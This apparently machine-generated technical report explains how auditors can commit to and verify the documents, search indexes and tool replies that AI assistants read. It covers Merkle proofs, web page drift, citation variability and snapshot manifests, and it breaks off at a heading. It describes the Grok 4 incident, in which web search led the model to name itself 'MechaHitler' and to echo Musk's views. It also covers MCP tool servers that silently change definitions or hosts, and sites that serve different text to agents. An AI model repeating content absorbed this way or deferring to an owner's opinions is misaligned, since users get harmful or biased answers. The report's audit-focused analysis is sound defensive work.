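# Committing to search results, document indexes and tool replies in AI systems

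## What does it mean to commit to an AI system that reads outside sources?

A cryptographic commitment is a short value that someone publishes so that others can detect any later change to a piece of data. The value is usually a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that a standard function computes from the data. The developer of a language model can commit to the model's weights, the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns input text into output text. Someone who tested the model in March can then use the commitment to check whether the weights have changed by June. But many deployed AI systems also act on text from outside the model, such as company documents, search results, web pages and replies from other programs. A commitment to the weights does not cover this text, which can change at any time.

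In this report, the provider is the party that runs the AI system or a search service the system uses. It may have reason to misreport what it did, usually an ordinary one such as saving money. The auditor checks the provider's claims, and may be a regulator, a business customer or a user with a complaint. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving that a paid language-model service ran the model it advertised, lists smaller models, shortened inputs and recycled answers among the ways to save money unnoticed. According to *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a search provider might also suppress unfavourable items about a sponsor, or answer from an old copy of its documents.

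### One question from start to finish

A kitchen appliance retailer might have a support assistant on its website that answers from an index of the company's documents and can also search the web. A customer writes, "My kettle is 40 days old and it leaks. Can I send it back?"

A language model alone would answer from what it learned in training about return policies in general, which wouldn't help this customer much. So the assistant first searches for documents, and the model uses them to answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave this technique its name, usually shortened to RAG.

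The search matches texts by meaning more than by shared words. A neural network turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers made so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The retailer has already embedded its documents and stored the results in a vector index, a data structure for finding the stored embeddings nearest to a query. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but for simplicity, suppose the question's embedding is (0.9, 0.1, 0.2). A document's score is the inner product of its embedding and the question's, calculated by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results.

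| Document | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.76 |
| Warranty terms | (0.7, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.70 |
| Delivery charges | (0.3, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.42 |
| Opening hours | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.28 |

The search returns the top two documents. The assistant then combines the retailer's standing instructions (the prompt), the two documents and the customer's question into the model's input. The model answers that the 30-day refund period is over but the two-year warranty covers leaks, so the shop will repair the kettle.

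Lewis and colleagues worked on a larger scale, splitting a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. In training, their system retrieved five or ten passages for each question. Comparing the question with every stored embedding takes too long at that scale, so the system used approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only part of the index and so may miss the nearest item.

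The retailer's assistant is also an agent, meaning a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their replies before the next step. Suppose the model has the warranty terms in its input and writes a request for a web search on the kettle's model number. Ordinary code runs the search, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. The input now includes the manufacturer's recall notice for the kettle, so the model changes its answer and advises the customer to stop using the kettle and claim a full refund. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a similar customer-support agent to explain why agents behave differently from run to run. In their account, each round goes from the agent's current state to an output, an action, an observation and then a new state, so an early difference can alter every later step.

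The recall page is live input, meaning text that a system fetches while running and that may change between requests. The company's own documents are also live input, though they change more slowly, since somebody at the retailer will eventually edit the returns policy.

### Commitments

Lecture notes from Stanford University introduce commitments through a coin flip over the telephone. Alice flips a coin and sends Bob the result in a locked box. Bob flips his own coin and announces the result. Then Alice sends the key, and they combine the two flips into one result. The box must keep Bob from seeing Alice's flip before he announces his own, and keep Alice from changing hers after she hears his.

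Cryptographers call these properties hiding and binding. Boneh and Chen define a commitment scheme in *Applied Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2025) as a pair of algorithms. The committing algorithm takes a message *m* and some randomness *r* and outputs *com*. The verifying algorithm takes all three and outputs 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The scheme is binding if no efficient adversary can find two different messages that both pass verification against the same *com*. It is hiding if *com* reveals nothing about the message.

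A hash function H gives a simple scheme of this kind, with *com* = H(*m*, *r*). With SHA-256, a common choice, *com* is 32 bytes long whether *m* is one sentence or a file of weights. There are far more possible messages than 32-byte values, so some messages must share a hash. Binding depends on nobody being able to find two such messages, which is why the definition mentions efficient adversaries.

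The randomness prevents others from finding a committed message by guessing. Suppose the retailer publishes the bare hash of its next returns policy, and a competitor knows the wording except for the number of days. The competitor can hash the policy with 1 day, 2 days and so on, and will probably find the match by 365. The Stanford notes explain that a bare hash of a guessable message does not hide it. Auditing relies mainly on binding, but a provider that wants to keep weights or documents secret also needs hiding.

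### Merkle trees

The retailer could commit to its whole document collection with a single hash, but an auditor would then need every document to check that the warranty terms belong to the collection. A Merkle tree removes that requirement. It hashes items in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single value, the Merkle root, which commits to every item.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, defines the hashes exactly. The hash of a document *d* is H(0x00 ‖ *d*), and the hash of a pair of hashes is H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right), where ‖ means joining end to end. The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a document.

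This example uses a toy hash and leaves out the first bytes so that the tree can be worked by hand. The hash of a pair (*a*, *b*) is the remainder when 10*a* + 7*b* + 3 is divided by 97. The four documents have the hashes 12, 58, 31 and 76.

```
                 53
              /      \
           44          69
          /  \        /  \
        12    58    31    76
   returns  warranty  delivery  hours
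```

The left pair gives 120 + 406 + 3 = 529, which leaves remainder 44. The right pair gives 310 + 532 + 3 = 845, which leaves remainder 69. Combining the two remainders gives 440 + 483 + 3 = 926, which leaves remainder 53, and the retailer publishes 53.

Months later, the customer wants proof that the warranty terms she received belong to the published collection. The retailer sends her the document, its position in the tree and two numbers, 12 and 69. She hashes the document herself and gets 58. She combines 12 with 58 to get 44, then 44 with 69 to get 53, which matches the published value. She does this without seeing the other three documents. If the retailer had quietly cut the warranty to one year, the document's hash would be different, say 59, and the same two steps would give her 51 and then 26 instead of 53.

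A toy hash with 97 possible values would not protect anyone, because the retailer could keep rewording its one-year warranty until a version hashed to 58, which would take about a hundred tries. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, which makes that search infeasible.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each added level doubles the number of documents the tree can hold. With four documents, the proof needs two hashes, and with *n* documents it needs log₂ *n*, rounded up. A membership proof among 2²⁰ (1,048,576) documents therefore takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For the 21 million passages of Lewis and colleagues, it would need at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

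The certificate logs of Laurie and colleagues have two limits that also apply to documents. First, the logs let others notice a bad certificate but do not stop an authority from issuing one. Similarly, the retailer can commit to a false document as easily as to a true one. Second, a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people. If the retailer gives the customer one root and the regulator another, both will find that their checks pass, so a root is useful only if everyone can confirm that they hold the same one.

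### What committing to the weights fixes

The assistant's answer depends on several inputs, and it helps to write them down:

*y* = F_W(*p*, *u*, *t*, *s*)

Here *y* is the output, *W* the model's weights, *p* the prompt, *u* the user's input, *t* the retrieved text and *s* a random seed. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, then usually draws one at random. The seed starts the random number generator, so the same seed gives the same draws. Hydari and Iqbal similarly write the model's output as a deterministic function of the weights, the input text, the rule for drawing words, the random state and the numerical environment.

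A commitment to *W* fixes the function F_W. The provider can commit to *p* and *s* as well, and the customer has her own copy of *u*, but none of this fixes *t*. If the manufacturer posts the recall on Tuesday, Monday's answer is F_W(*p*, *u*, *t*₁, *s*) and Wednesday's is F_W(*p*, *u*, *t*₂, *s*). On Monday the assistant offers a repair, and on Wednesday it tells the customer to stop using the kettle. The answers differ even though the weights match the commitment on both days and nobody has cheated.

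Lewis and colleagues measured how much the output can change in this way, although their purpose was to show that new documents can update a system without retraining. They listed 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the same model who held each post, once with an older index of Wikipedia and once with a newer one.

| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
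|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The posts were deliberately chosen to show a large gap, since every one had a new holder. The gap would be much smaller on questions with stable answers. But for these questions, the choice of index determined most of the system's answers, while the weights stayed the same.

For an agent, the formula applies once per step, and *t* grows as tool replies come in. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) defines a tool as a function from a query string to a reply string. Hydari and Iqbal add a second argument, the state of the outside world at that moment (files, databases, the clock, the contents of web pages). Grigor and colleagues can leave it out because they assume the outside services are trusted and want to catch tampering by whoever hosts the agent. For an auditor who wants to know what the assistant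 will do next month, the second argument is the main difficulty, because no seed controls it and no provider can commit to it in advance.

Even with all five inputs fixed, *y* can vary a little. Servers process several customers' requests together, and *BlockLock* (2026) describes how a change in the other requests alone can alter the order of the arithmetic, tip a near-tie between two words and change the output for an identical prompt. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab obtained bit-identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of one model, with a throughput penalty of about 61.5% in its first implementation. The numerical environment therefore belongs in the formula too, but unlike the web, the provider can control it if it accepts lower throughput.

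### Four claims that need different evidence

When the retailer defends its answer about the kettle, it may be making any of four claims about the text behind it:

1. The system read this text.
2. The source really sent it.
3. The search that chose it was correct.
4. The system would behave the same way again.

They are easy to confuse, and any combination of them can fail. The assistant may have read a recall page that the retailer invented. The page may be genuine, but the search may have missed a newer one that withdrew the recall. Or everything may have been correct on Wednesday, but the page is gone by Friday.

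A hash by itself supports only the claim about reading, and only partly. Suppose the retailer gives the customer a hash of the model's complete input together with the answer. In a later dispute, the retailer has to produce that exact input and cannot substitute a more convenient one. But it could have hashed one text and fed the model another, so the hash establishes only which text the retailer put on record at the time. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, build a record of conversations from hash chains and Merkle trees, and have both the user and the server sign the top value. The signatures strengthen the evidence for the question and the answer, which the user saw, but would do less for a passage that the assistant fetched without showing her. Xing and colleagues do not try to verify the model's reasoning.

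A hash can't prove the claim about the source, because it fits a page the retailer typed up itself just as well as a page from the manufacturer. Web encryption doesn't prove it either, even though browsers check a website's identity. Boneh and Chen explain that the website signs only the opening of the connection. After that, both sides hold the same session key, and the party that received the page can use it to forge an encrypted reply. The retailer therefore needs outside help, for instance a notarised transcript, which is a record of an encrypted web exchange co-signed by a third party so that others can check where it came from. The retailer's own documents are easier to handle because the retailer is the source, and a Merkle proof ties the text to the collection it published.

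That Merkle proof doesn't show whether the search was correct. A retailer that wants to avoid paying for repairs could have its search return the delivery charges instead of the warranty terms and still attach a valid membership proof. Qiu and colleagues list subtler versions, such as searching less of the index than promised or skipping computationally heavy steps, which a customer who sees only the results would find hard to notice. They count a search as correct if it returns exactly what the published procedure gives on the committed snapshot, which is a document collection and its index fixed as they stood at one moment. This definition doesn't cover whether the question's embedding was right or whether the snapshot is current. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) also defines correctness relative to the index, because an approximate search over the same documents can return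 different results with a different index.

The claim that the system will behave the same way again holds only if every input of F_W can be supplied again, and some of those inputs are stored on other people's servers. A hash lets the auditor recognise an old page if someone still has a copy, but she cannot recover the page from the hash.

Two other tools can establish more than a hash can. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that it carried out a computation on hidden data correctly, while revealing nothing beyond the stated result. In an example from Boneh and Chen, a company commits to a secret financial model, and a customer sends in her data and receives a decision. The accompanying proof shows that the company holds a model which matches the commitment and gives this decision on her data. For the assistant, such a proof would supply what is missing from the claim about reading,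 because it ties the answer to the recorded input as well as to the weights. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can attest which program it is running. It usually requires far less computation than a proof, but the auditor has to trust the hardware. According to Song, this includes relying on the chip vendor's root keys and firmware and on the chip's resistance to leaks.

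Neither tool covers a whole run by itself. Grigor and colleagues treat the model and each tool as separate components, each with its own kind of proof, and show that the combination is secure only against attackers that every component can withstand. If the retailer proves its search cryptographically, has a notary co-sign the recall page and runs the model on protected hardware, the customer has to trust both the notary and the chip maker.

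In Song's design, the provider commits to the weights, the hidden prompts and the rule for drawing words, and proves within published tolerances that they produced the response. Tool replies enter the proof as part of the provider's hidden data, but proving that they are true is an explicit non-goal. The retailer could therefore provide a valid proof for an answer based on a recall the manufacturer never announced.

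## How much do search results, indexes and tool replies change?

In the kettle example, the assistant's advice changed when one web page changed. How often this happens to a real system depends on where its text comes from. A company's own index changes only when someone at the company changes it. Website owners can change their pages at any time, and AI search products cite different sources from one minute to the next even when the pages stay the same. A tool's inputs, replies or servers can change while its name stays the same.

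### Private indexes

The retailer's own index is the easiest case. Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, used a test tool called ReproRAG to measure how an update changes search results. They indexed about 7,920 documents and recorded the top 50 results for each of 100 queries. Then they added about 1,980 documents and ran the same queries again. On average, about 80% of the old results were still in the top 50, and these stayed in exactly the same relative order. The average hardly differed between three common types of approximate index, though on one of them single queries ranged from 64% to 92%.

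Both findings are close to what we would expect. The added documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection, so if they were about as relevant as the old ones, they should take about a fifth of the places, or 10 out of 50. The remaining old documents keep their order because each document's score depends only on its own embedding and the query's. By the same reasoning, a company that adds 1% to its collection should see about one result in a hundred replaced, unless the new documents are about exactly what customers ask.

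A stable order doesn't help much if the assistant reads only the top few results. Suppose the retailer adds a price list for repairs, with the embedding (0.8, 0.1, 0.0). Its score for the kettle question is 0.72 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.73, between the returns policy (0.76) and the warranty terms (0.70). The assistant still reads only two documents, so it misses the warranty terms, which are now third. It quotes the customer for a paid repair even though the warranty terms haven't changed.

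Replacing the embedding model changes the results much more. Wang and Tallent ran 100 queries over 5,000 documents with three embedding models, comparing each query with every document so that an approximate index could not cause differences. Any two of the models agreed on only 43% to 54% of the top 50 results, and they ranked the results they shared quite differently. A provider that upgrades its embedding model can therefore replace about half of a result list even if the documents stay the same.

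How a provider divides long documents into passages also affects which answers a search can find. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divided the same 20,958 paragraphs into passages of 80, 100, 120 or 140 tokens (words or pieces of words) and discarded very short leftovers. With 80-token passages, 23 of 500 test questions lost their answer before any search began, compared with 3 with 140-token passages. Discarding fewer leftovers would probably have saved some of these answers. A Merkle root over the original documents would stay the same if the provider divided them differently or changed the embedding model.

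A search can return exactly the same results each time if nothing changes. Wang and Tallent built each index five times from the same stored embeddings, with fixed random seeds, and ran the same queries each time. The results were identical for every type of index, including the approximate ones, and also when four machines shared the search. An approximate search may still miss some matches, but under these conditions it misses the same ones every time. So the retailer can keep its own index from changing, but not the web.

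### Web pages

The simplest change to measure is the disappearance of a page. In *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of nearly one million pages that the public archive Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023, and tried to open them in October 2023. They found that 38% of the pages from 2013 were gone, as were about one in five from 2021 and 8% from 2023, which were at most ten months old. Rates differ between parts of the web. On German university sites, about 27% of addresses turned over each year between 2013 and 2021, according to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026).

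Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as gone only if trying to open it clearly failed, such as with a "not found" error. They counted a page as present even if its text was entirely new. Such a change is harder for an auditor to detect than a missing page, which produces a visible failure.

For *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) fetched 4,795 web addresses in October 2026 and checked the text they returned as well as the error codes. The addresses came from ExpertQA, a collection of expert-checked claims from AI answers and the pages cited for them. By error code alone, 11.8% of the addresses were dead. But servers often send a success code with an error message, an unrelated homepage or a placeholder for an abandoned site. With those included, 16.0% of the addresses no longer served the cited content.

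Zhang then used a language model to judge whether each page still supported the claim. Among pages that were readable and had supported the claim in 2023, 5.8% no longer did. If Zhang had treated every success code as a real page, the figure would have been 21.9%, because a page that only reads "Loading..." supports no claim. The lower figure is the better estimate, but only 40.5% of the claim-source pairs led to a readable page, and the pages that blocked Zhang's program may have changed more or less than the others.

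Older work gives a far higher rate. Jones and colleagues (2016), as summarised in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026), found that over 75% of the web references in their scholarly sample pointed to content that had changed since the citation. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Redesigning the kettle's recall page would count as a change for Jones but not for Zhang, because the recall itself would be intact. Adding a sentence that withdrew the recall would count for both. Pages that are actively maintained can also change in meaning. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that news sites often change published articles without notice, in ways that go beyond fixing typos.

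### Search results and cited sources

An AI search product's citations would vary even if no web page changed. Researchers usually measure this variation with the Jaccard index, the number of sources two answers share divided by the total number of distinct sources they cite. If two answers cite ten sources each and share five, the index is 5/15, or 0.33.

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity 32 questions every day for about six weeks, with some gaps. They also asked the same questions up to ten times within 24 hours. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, asked ChatGPT 100 questions three times on each of 12 occasions over six days and compared the websites it cited.

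| Study | Overlap between repeats close together | Overlap between different days |
|---|---|---|
| Schulte and colleagues, four products | 0.32–0.43 (within 24 hours) | 0.34–0.42 (consecutive days) |
| Mehri and colleagues, ChatGPT | 0.304 (same occasion) | 0.279 |

In both studies, answers differed almost as much when the researchers asked again at once as when they waited a day. Two equally long lists with an overlap index of 0.35 share about half their sources, so Schulte and colleagues overstate the change when they take that value to mean that about 65% of sources change from one day to the next. Mehri and colleagues run a company that sells this kind of measurement, so they have an interest in showing that a single measurement is unreliable, but the two studies agree.

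An auditor who asks a question only once a day cannot tell chance from real change. Suppose a search product cites a page about a kettle recall on about half of all days. The page may always be available, with the product citing it half the time by chance. Or the product may drop and restore the page, so that it is available on a random half of days and cited on each of them. Her daily record would look the same in both cases, but she can separate them by asking twice a day. When the first answer cites the page, the second will also cite it half the time if the page is always available, and every time if its availability changes from day to day.

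Mehri and colleagues prove a general version of this. With one query per occasion, the data depend only on the product of the two probabilities, so collecting data for more days cannot separate them. In Google's AI Overviews, 45.7% of the sources that appeared in one round of measurements were missing from the next, but they estimate that only 4.5% had really dropped out. The estimate relies on a statistical model that they fitted to other data and have not finished reviewing.

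Much of the chance variation seems to start with the search queries. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) repeatedly sent 651 questions about home internet service to a small model behind ChatGPT. The model wrote about four new search queries each time it received a question. Between two runs on the same day, the Jaccard index (where 1 means identical sets) was 0.027 for the queries and 0.15 for the cited pages. The searches returned an average of 26 pages per question and the model cited 3, so a list of citations covers only a small part of the text that may have influenced an answer.

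When the model writes its own queries, a different seed *s* can lead to different queries and so to different retrieved text *t*. This complicates the formula *y* = F_W(*p*, *u*, *t*, *s*), which treats *t* and *s* as separate inputs. A provider that runs the model itself can fix the seed, but a customer who buys search as a finished service generally can't.

Citations also change gradually, in addition to varying by chance. Chen and Koudas also collected answers daily for 90 days and counted how often each page was cited in each two-week period. For ChatGPT, the counts for pages of the same website shared 40% of their variation with the counts two weeks later, but only 14% with those ten weeks later. An auditor who approved a system in June would therefore know little about which pages it relied on in September.

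Changes to web pages explain little of the short-term change in citations. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports large swings in how often search products cited particular websites while the hashes of most cited pages stayed the same. Citations can also continue after a page is deleted. In an experiment in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers published 27 articles and deleted them on day 11, but the Chinese chatbot Doubao still cited deleted material on days 12 to 15, perhaps from a stored copy. A provider may therefore be telling the truth when it says its assistant read a page that had already been deleted.

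How stable the sources are also depends on the question. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) compares two rounds of the same queries to Asta, a research assistant from the institute Ai2. In the second round, 21 of the 22 references for one query appeared again, but only 13 of 38 did for another. All of these figures concern sources that AI products cite. They may not apply to an assistant that reads a plain list of search results, since Schulte and colleagues describe the result lists of ordinary search engines as comparatively stable, although they did not measure them.

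### Tools that change after approval

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A tool server sends the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. The model uses this list to decide which tool to call. The user or the company running the agent may approve a tool once and then let the agent call it many times.

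In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had a change in their description, software packages or network address between versions. Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or the destination changes, and 40.6% of the servers had at least one silent change. Many of these must be harmless, since a small correction to a description counts. The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't store tool definitions, so it has no record of what an approved tool used to accept.

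The agent's own software often fails to detect a changed definition. *SchemaCaps* (2026) describes a test in which a server offered a tool for reading files. Partway through the session, the server removed a restriction on which files the tool could read and added an input for a web address, but kept the tool's name and description the same. The official MCP software kits for Python and TypeScript both then sent a call that only the new definition allowed. A kit from the company Vercel did the same by default, although developers can switch on a warning.

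A provider can detect a changed tool definition by storing a hash of each definition, and can ask for new approval when the hash changes. That check misses a tool whose definition stays the same while its replies change. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the replies of 59 tools from 16 published servers and repeated the requests over eleven weeks. They held the version numbers fixed and ignored details such as timestamps, which change on every call. Seven of the tools still came to give different replies, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. The sample is small, but it shows that a fixed version number doesn't guarantee fixed replies.

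*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents a case where the same request to GitHub's MCP server has different results in different versions. If an agent asks the server to create a repository and gives only a name, version 1.3.0 makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. The newer default is safer, but a company that tested its agent on 1.4.0 and later returned to 1.3.0 because of an unrelated fault would start publishing its code, even though the agent's request was identical.

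Other tools stop working. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that the share of remote MCP servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

### Pages that differ by visitor

A website can send different text to two visitors at the same moment, because each request includes information about the visitor, such as a network address, the type of software and any cookies from earlier visits. An auditor who opens a page that an assistant cited may therefore find different text even if the page has not changed.

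The content retrieved from a page depends partly on the software that fetches it. Zhang fetched pages both with a simple program that downloads the text and with an automated browser that also runs the page's scripts. The simple program was refused by 21.5% of all pages, and the browser got a success code from 43.5% of those. Even where both programs got a success code and the browser received the main content, the simple program received nothing usable from 11.4% of pages. Sometimes only the browser failed. An auditor who checks a source in an ordinary browser may therefore see text that the assistant never received.

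Some sites have a separate version for machines. Zhang identified 107 sites among the 10,000 most popular that return a page in Markdown, a plain text format that suits language models, when a program requests it. This page may well have the same content as the one for people, but the site's owner could also let the two become different over time. Other sites might mislead certain visitors on purpose. Kirchner and colleagues set up their own websites, asked eight web archives to copy them and recorded the network addresses and connection details of the archives' programs. They showed that a site can use these details to recognise an archive and send it different content. A site could do the same to an AI agent if the agent's requests are as easy to recognise.

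Pages can vary with the visitor's location for ordinary reasons. The kettle's manufacturer might recall only the model sold in Britain and show the notice only to British visitors. If the retailer's assistant runs in an Irish data centre, it may find no recall, although the customer in Leeds can see one on her phone. Some pages in Zhang's sample returned only a message that the visitor's location was not supported, but Zhang fetched every page from one place, so could not measure how many differ between countries. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) directly compares results for the same information needs in Chinese and in English. The websites behind Google's AI overviews overlapped little between the two languages.

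Personalisation and A/B tests are harder to measure from outside. A personalised page depends on what the site knows about the visitor, and Zhang's browser started every visit without cookies, which left little to personalise. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page or ranking to randomly chosen visitors and compares how they respond. If a search product assigned each request at random to one of two ranking methods, the effect would look like the same-day disagreement in the table above. Mehri and colleagues' method can separate random variation from change over time, but it can't show whether the random variation comes from the language model or from a company's experiment.

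### Grok's search for its own surname

In July 2025, text from the web changed the answers that xAI's model Grok 4 gave about itself. The model has no surname. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Willison (2025), when users asked for one, the model searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that the model then gave this name as its own.

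An earlier incident had a different cause. On 7 July, xAI changed the code around the Grok account on the social network X, and the account produced offensive posts for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that the change had mistakenly restored outdated instructions. Web search played no part in that explanation. But the meme probably came from this incident, and if so, Grok 4 repeated a failure that xAI had already dealt with, because a record of it was still on the web.

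According to the same statement, when users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic and tried to match it. A new post by Musk could therefore change Grok's answer overnight without anyone at xAI modifying the system.

xAI's account of the repair mentions only changes to the prompt. In the terms of the formula, *t* caused the fault and the company changed *p* to fix it, so a commitment to the weights would have shown nothing unusual before, during or after. The new prompt told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for such questions. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

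## How can a changing document index be frozen and committed?

Because the retailer controls its own index, it can take a snapshot, publish a commitment to it and answer every question from that snapshot until it publishes the next one. For an auditor to repeat a search later, the commitment has to cover everything that affects the results, not just the text of the documents.

### What a snapshot has to include

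Suppose the retailer wants to pay for fewer kettle repairs. If its commitment leaves out part of the snapshot, the retailer can change that part without being detected.

| Part left out | What the retailer could do |
|---|---|
| Document text | Cut the warranty from two years to one |
| Division into passages | Split the warranty terms so that "leaks" and "two years" fall into different passages |
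| Embedding model and its numerical precision | Embed customers' questions with a cheaper model that doesn't match the stored vectors |
| Vectors | Store a false embedding for the warranty terms, so that questions about leaks don't find them |
| Index structure | Remove the links that lead a search to the warranty terms |
| Search parameters | Examine fewer documents per question |
| Access filters | Label the warranty terms "staff only" |

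A Merkle root over the documents rules out only the first of these changes. To cover the rest, the retailer can also hash the passages, the vectors and the index, and publish a manifest. This is a short file that lists these hashes, the search parameters, the filter rules and a hash of the embedding model.

If a commitment covers both the model and the vectors, an auditor with access to them can embed a passage and compare the result with the stored vector. She also needs to know the numerical precision, because search systems often round embeddings to save memory or reduce the computation needed for proofs. On one collection of image descriptors, Avramov and colleagues found that rounding to 8-bit integers lowered the share of queries for which the search returned the true nearest neighbour from 92.6% to 87.4%. Qiu and colleagues rounded to 16 bits, and their search quality barely changed.

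Access filters are easy to forget because they often run in a separate program. *TrustChain-RAG* (Dzialo, 2026) describes a system for regulated companies in which the hash of each new document also covers its classification and the permissions needed to read it. Search results also depend on who is asking, so these labels are not enough. In one example, a researcher may read restricted documents only if they are about pharmacology and in English or French, so she cannot see a restricted document in German. The system therefore also records every change to a user's role, which lets an auditor reconstruct what that user could see at any past moment.

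### Clusters and compressed vectors

The index structure affects the results because it determines which embeddings a search reads. Two types are common, and the simpler is the inverted file index (IVF), which sorts the embeddings into clusters. The k-means algorithm chooses a centre for each cluster, and each embedding goes into the list of its nearest centre. The search compares the question's embedding with the centres and then reads only the closest lists. In a test with 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a standard collection for search research, Qiu and colleagues used 8,192 lists and read 64 of them for each question, or 1 in 128. If the warranty terms are in the 65th-closest list, the search misses them, even if they match the question perfectly.

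Many IVF indexes also compress their vectors by product quantization (PQ). This method takes the difference between a vector and its cluster's centre, cuts it into pieces, and replaces each piece with the position of the most similar entry in a codebook, a table of typical pieces. Qiu and colleagues use 8 pieces and 256 codebook entries for each, so each piece takes one byte and a vector of 384 four-byte numbers shrinks from 1,536 bytes to 8.

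Those 8 bytes have no meaning without the codebook. Each entry stands for a piece of about 34,000 passages on average (8.8 million divided by 256). The retailer could move all of these passages closer to a question or further away by editing one entry, without changing any stored vector.

### Layered graphs

The other common type is the hierarchical navigable small world graph (HNSW), which links each embedding to a limited number of similar ones. A search starts at an entry point and moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the question's embedding. The index has several layers to shorten this route. The lowest layer holds every embedding, and each layer above holds a smaller random sample with longer links (Martinico, Nardini and colleagues, 2026, *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo*). The search covers most of the distance in the upper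 layers, then makes a finer search in the lowest one.

The builder draws each item's highest layer at random. *Exploiting Structural Properties for Efficient Constraint-Aware HNSW Hyperparameter Tuning* (2026) includes the formula for the draw, and with the constant given in *ACORN* (2024) it becomes

*l* = ⌊−ln(*U*) / ln(*M*)⌋

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1, *M* limits the number of links per item, and the brackets mean rounding down. With *M* = 16, an item appears above the bottom layer only if *U* is at most 1/16, and reaches the layer above that only if *U* is at most 1/256. A second build with new random numbers puts different items in the upper layers.

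### Why the documents alone don't determine the index

The order in which the builder inserts the documents can also change the links, so committing to the documents alone doesn't ensure that the auditor can build the same index herself. For example, suppose each embedding is a single number: 0 for the opening hours, 2 for the delivery charges, 5 for the returns policy and 9 for the warranty terms. The graph has one layer, and the builder links each new document to the nearest one already there. The customer's question about her leaking kettle has the embedding 8, so the warranty terms are the best match.

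The search starts at the document on delivery charges. It moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the question and stops when no neighbour is closer than the current document.

| Order of insertion | Links | Path of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, delivery, returns, warranty | 0–2, 2–5, 5–9 | Delivery → returns → warranty |
| Hours, warranty, delivery, returns | 0–9, 0–2, 2–5 | Delivery → returns |

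In the second graph, the returns policy has no link to the warranty terms, so the search stops at the returns policy. The customer learns that her 30 days are over but hears nothing about the warranty. Real searches keep several candidates, which makes such misses rarer. A search that kept three candidates here would have found the warranty terms through the opening hours.

Insertion order can also affect how many of the true nearest neighbours a search finds in real HNSW indexes, according to *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024). The paper warns especially about collections whose content changes over time, for instance when a company adds a new category of products.

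Cluster indexes have a similar problem, because k-means usually starts from randomly chosen centres and can end with different clusters. Wang and Tallent got identical results from repeated builds when they reused the same stored embeddings and random seeds. The retailer could commit to such a recipe, including the software version and insertion order, but many programs insert items on several threads at once, which makes the exact order depend on timing. An auditor would also need all the documents to rebuild the index. It is safer to commit to the finished index and treat the recipe as extra evidence. For a graph, the commitment includes the entry point, since *Exact and Deterministic Patch Descriptor Retrieval via Hierarchical Normalization* (2026) lists the choice of entry point and build order among the reasons HNSW results vary.

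### The snapshot layer in V3DB

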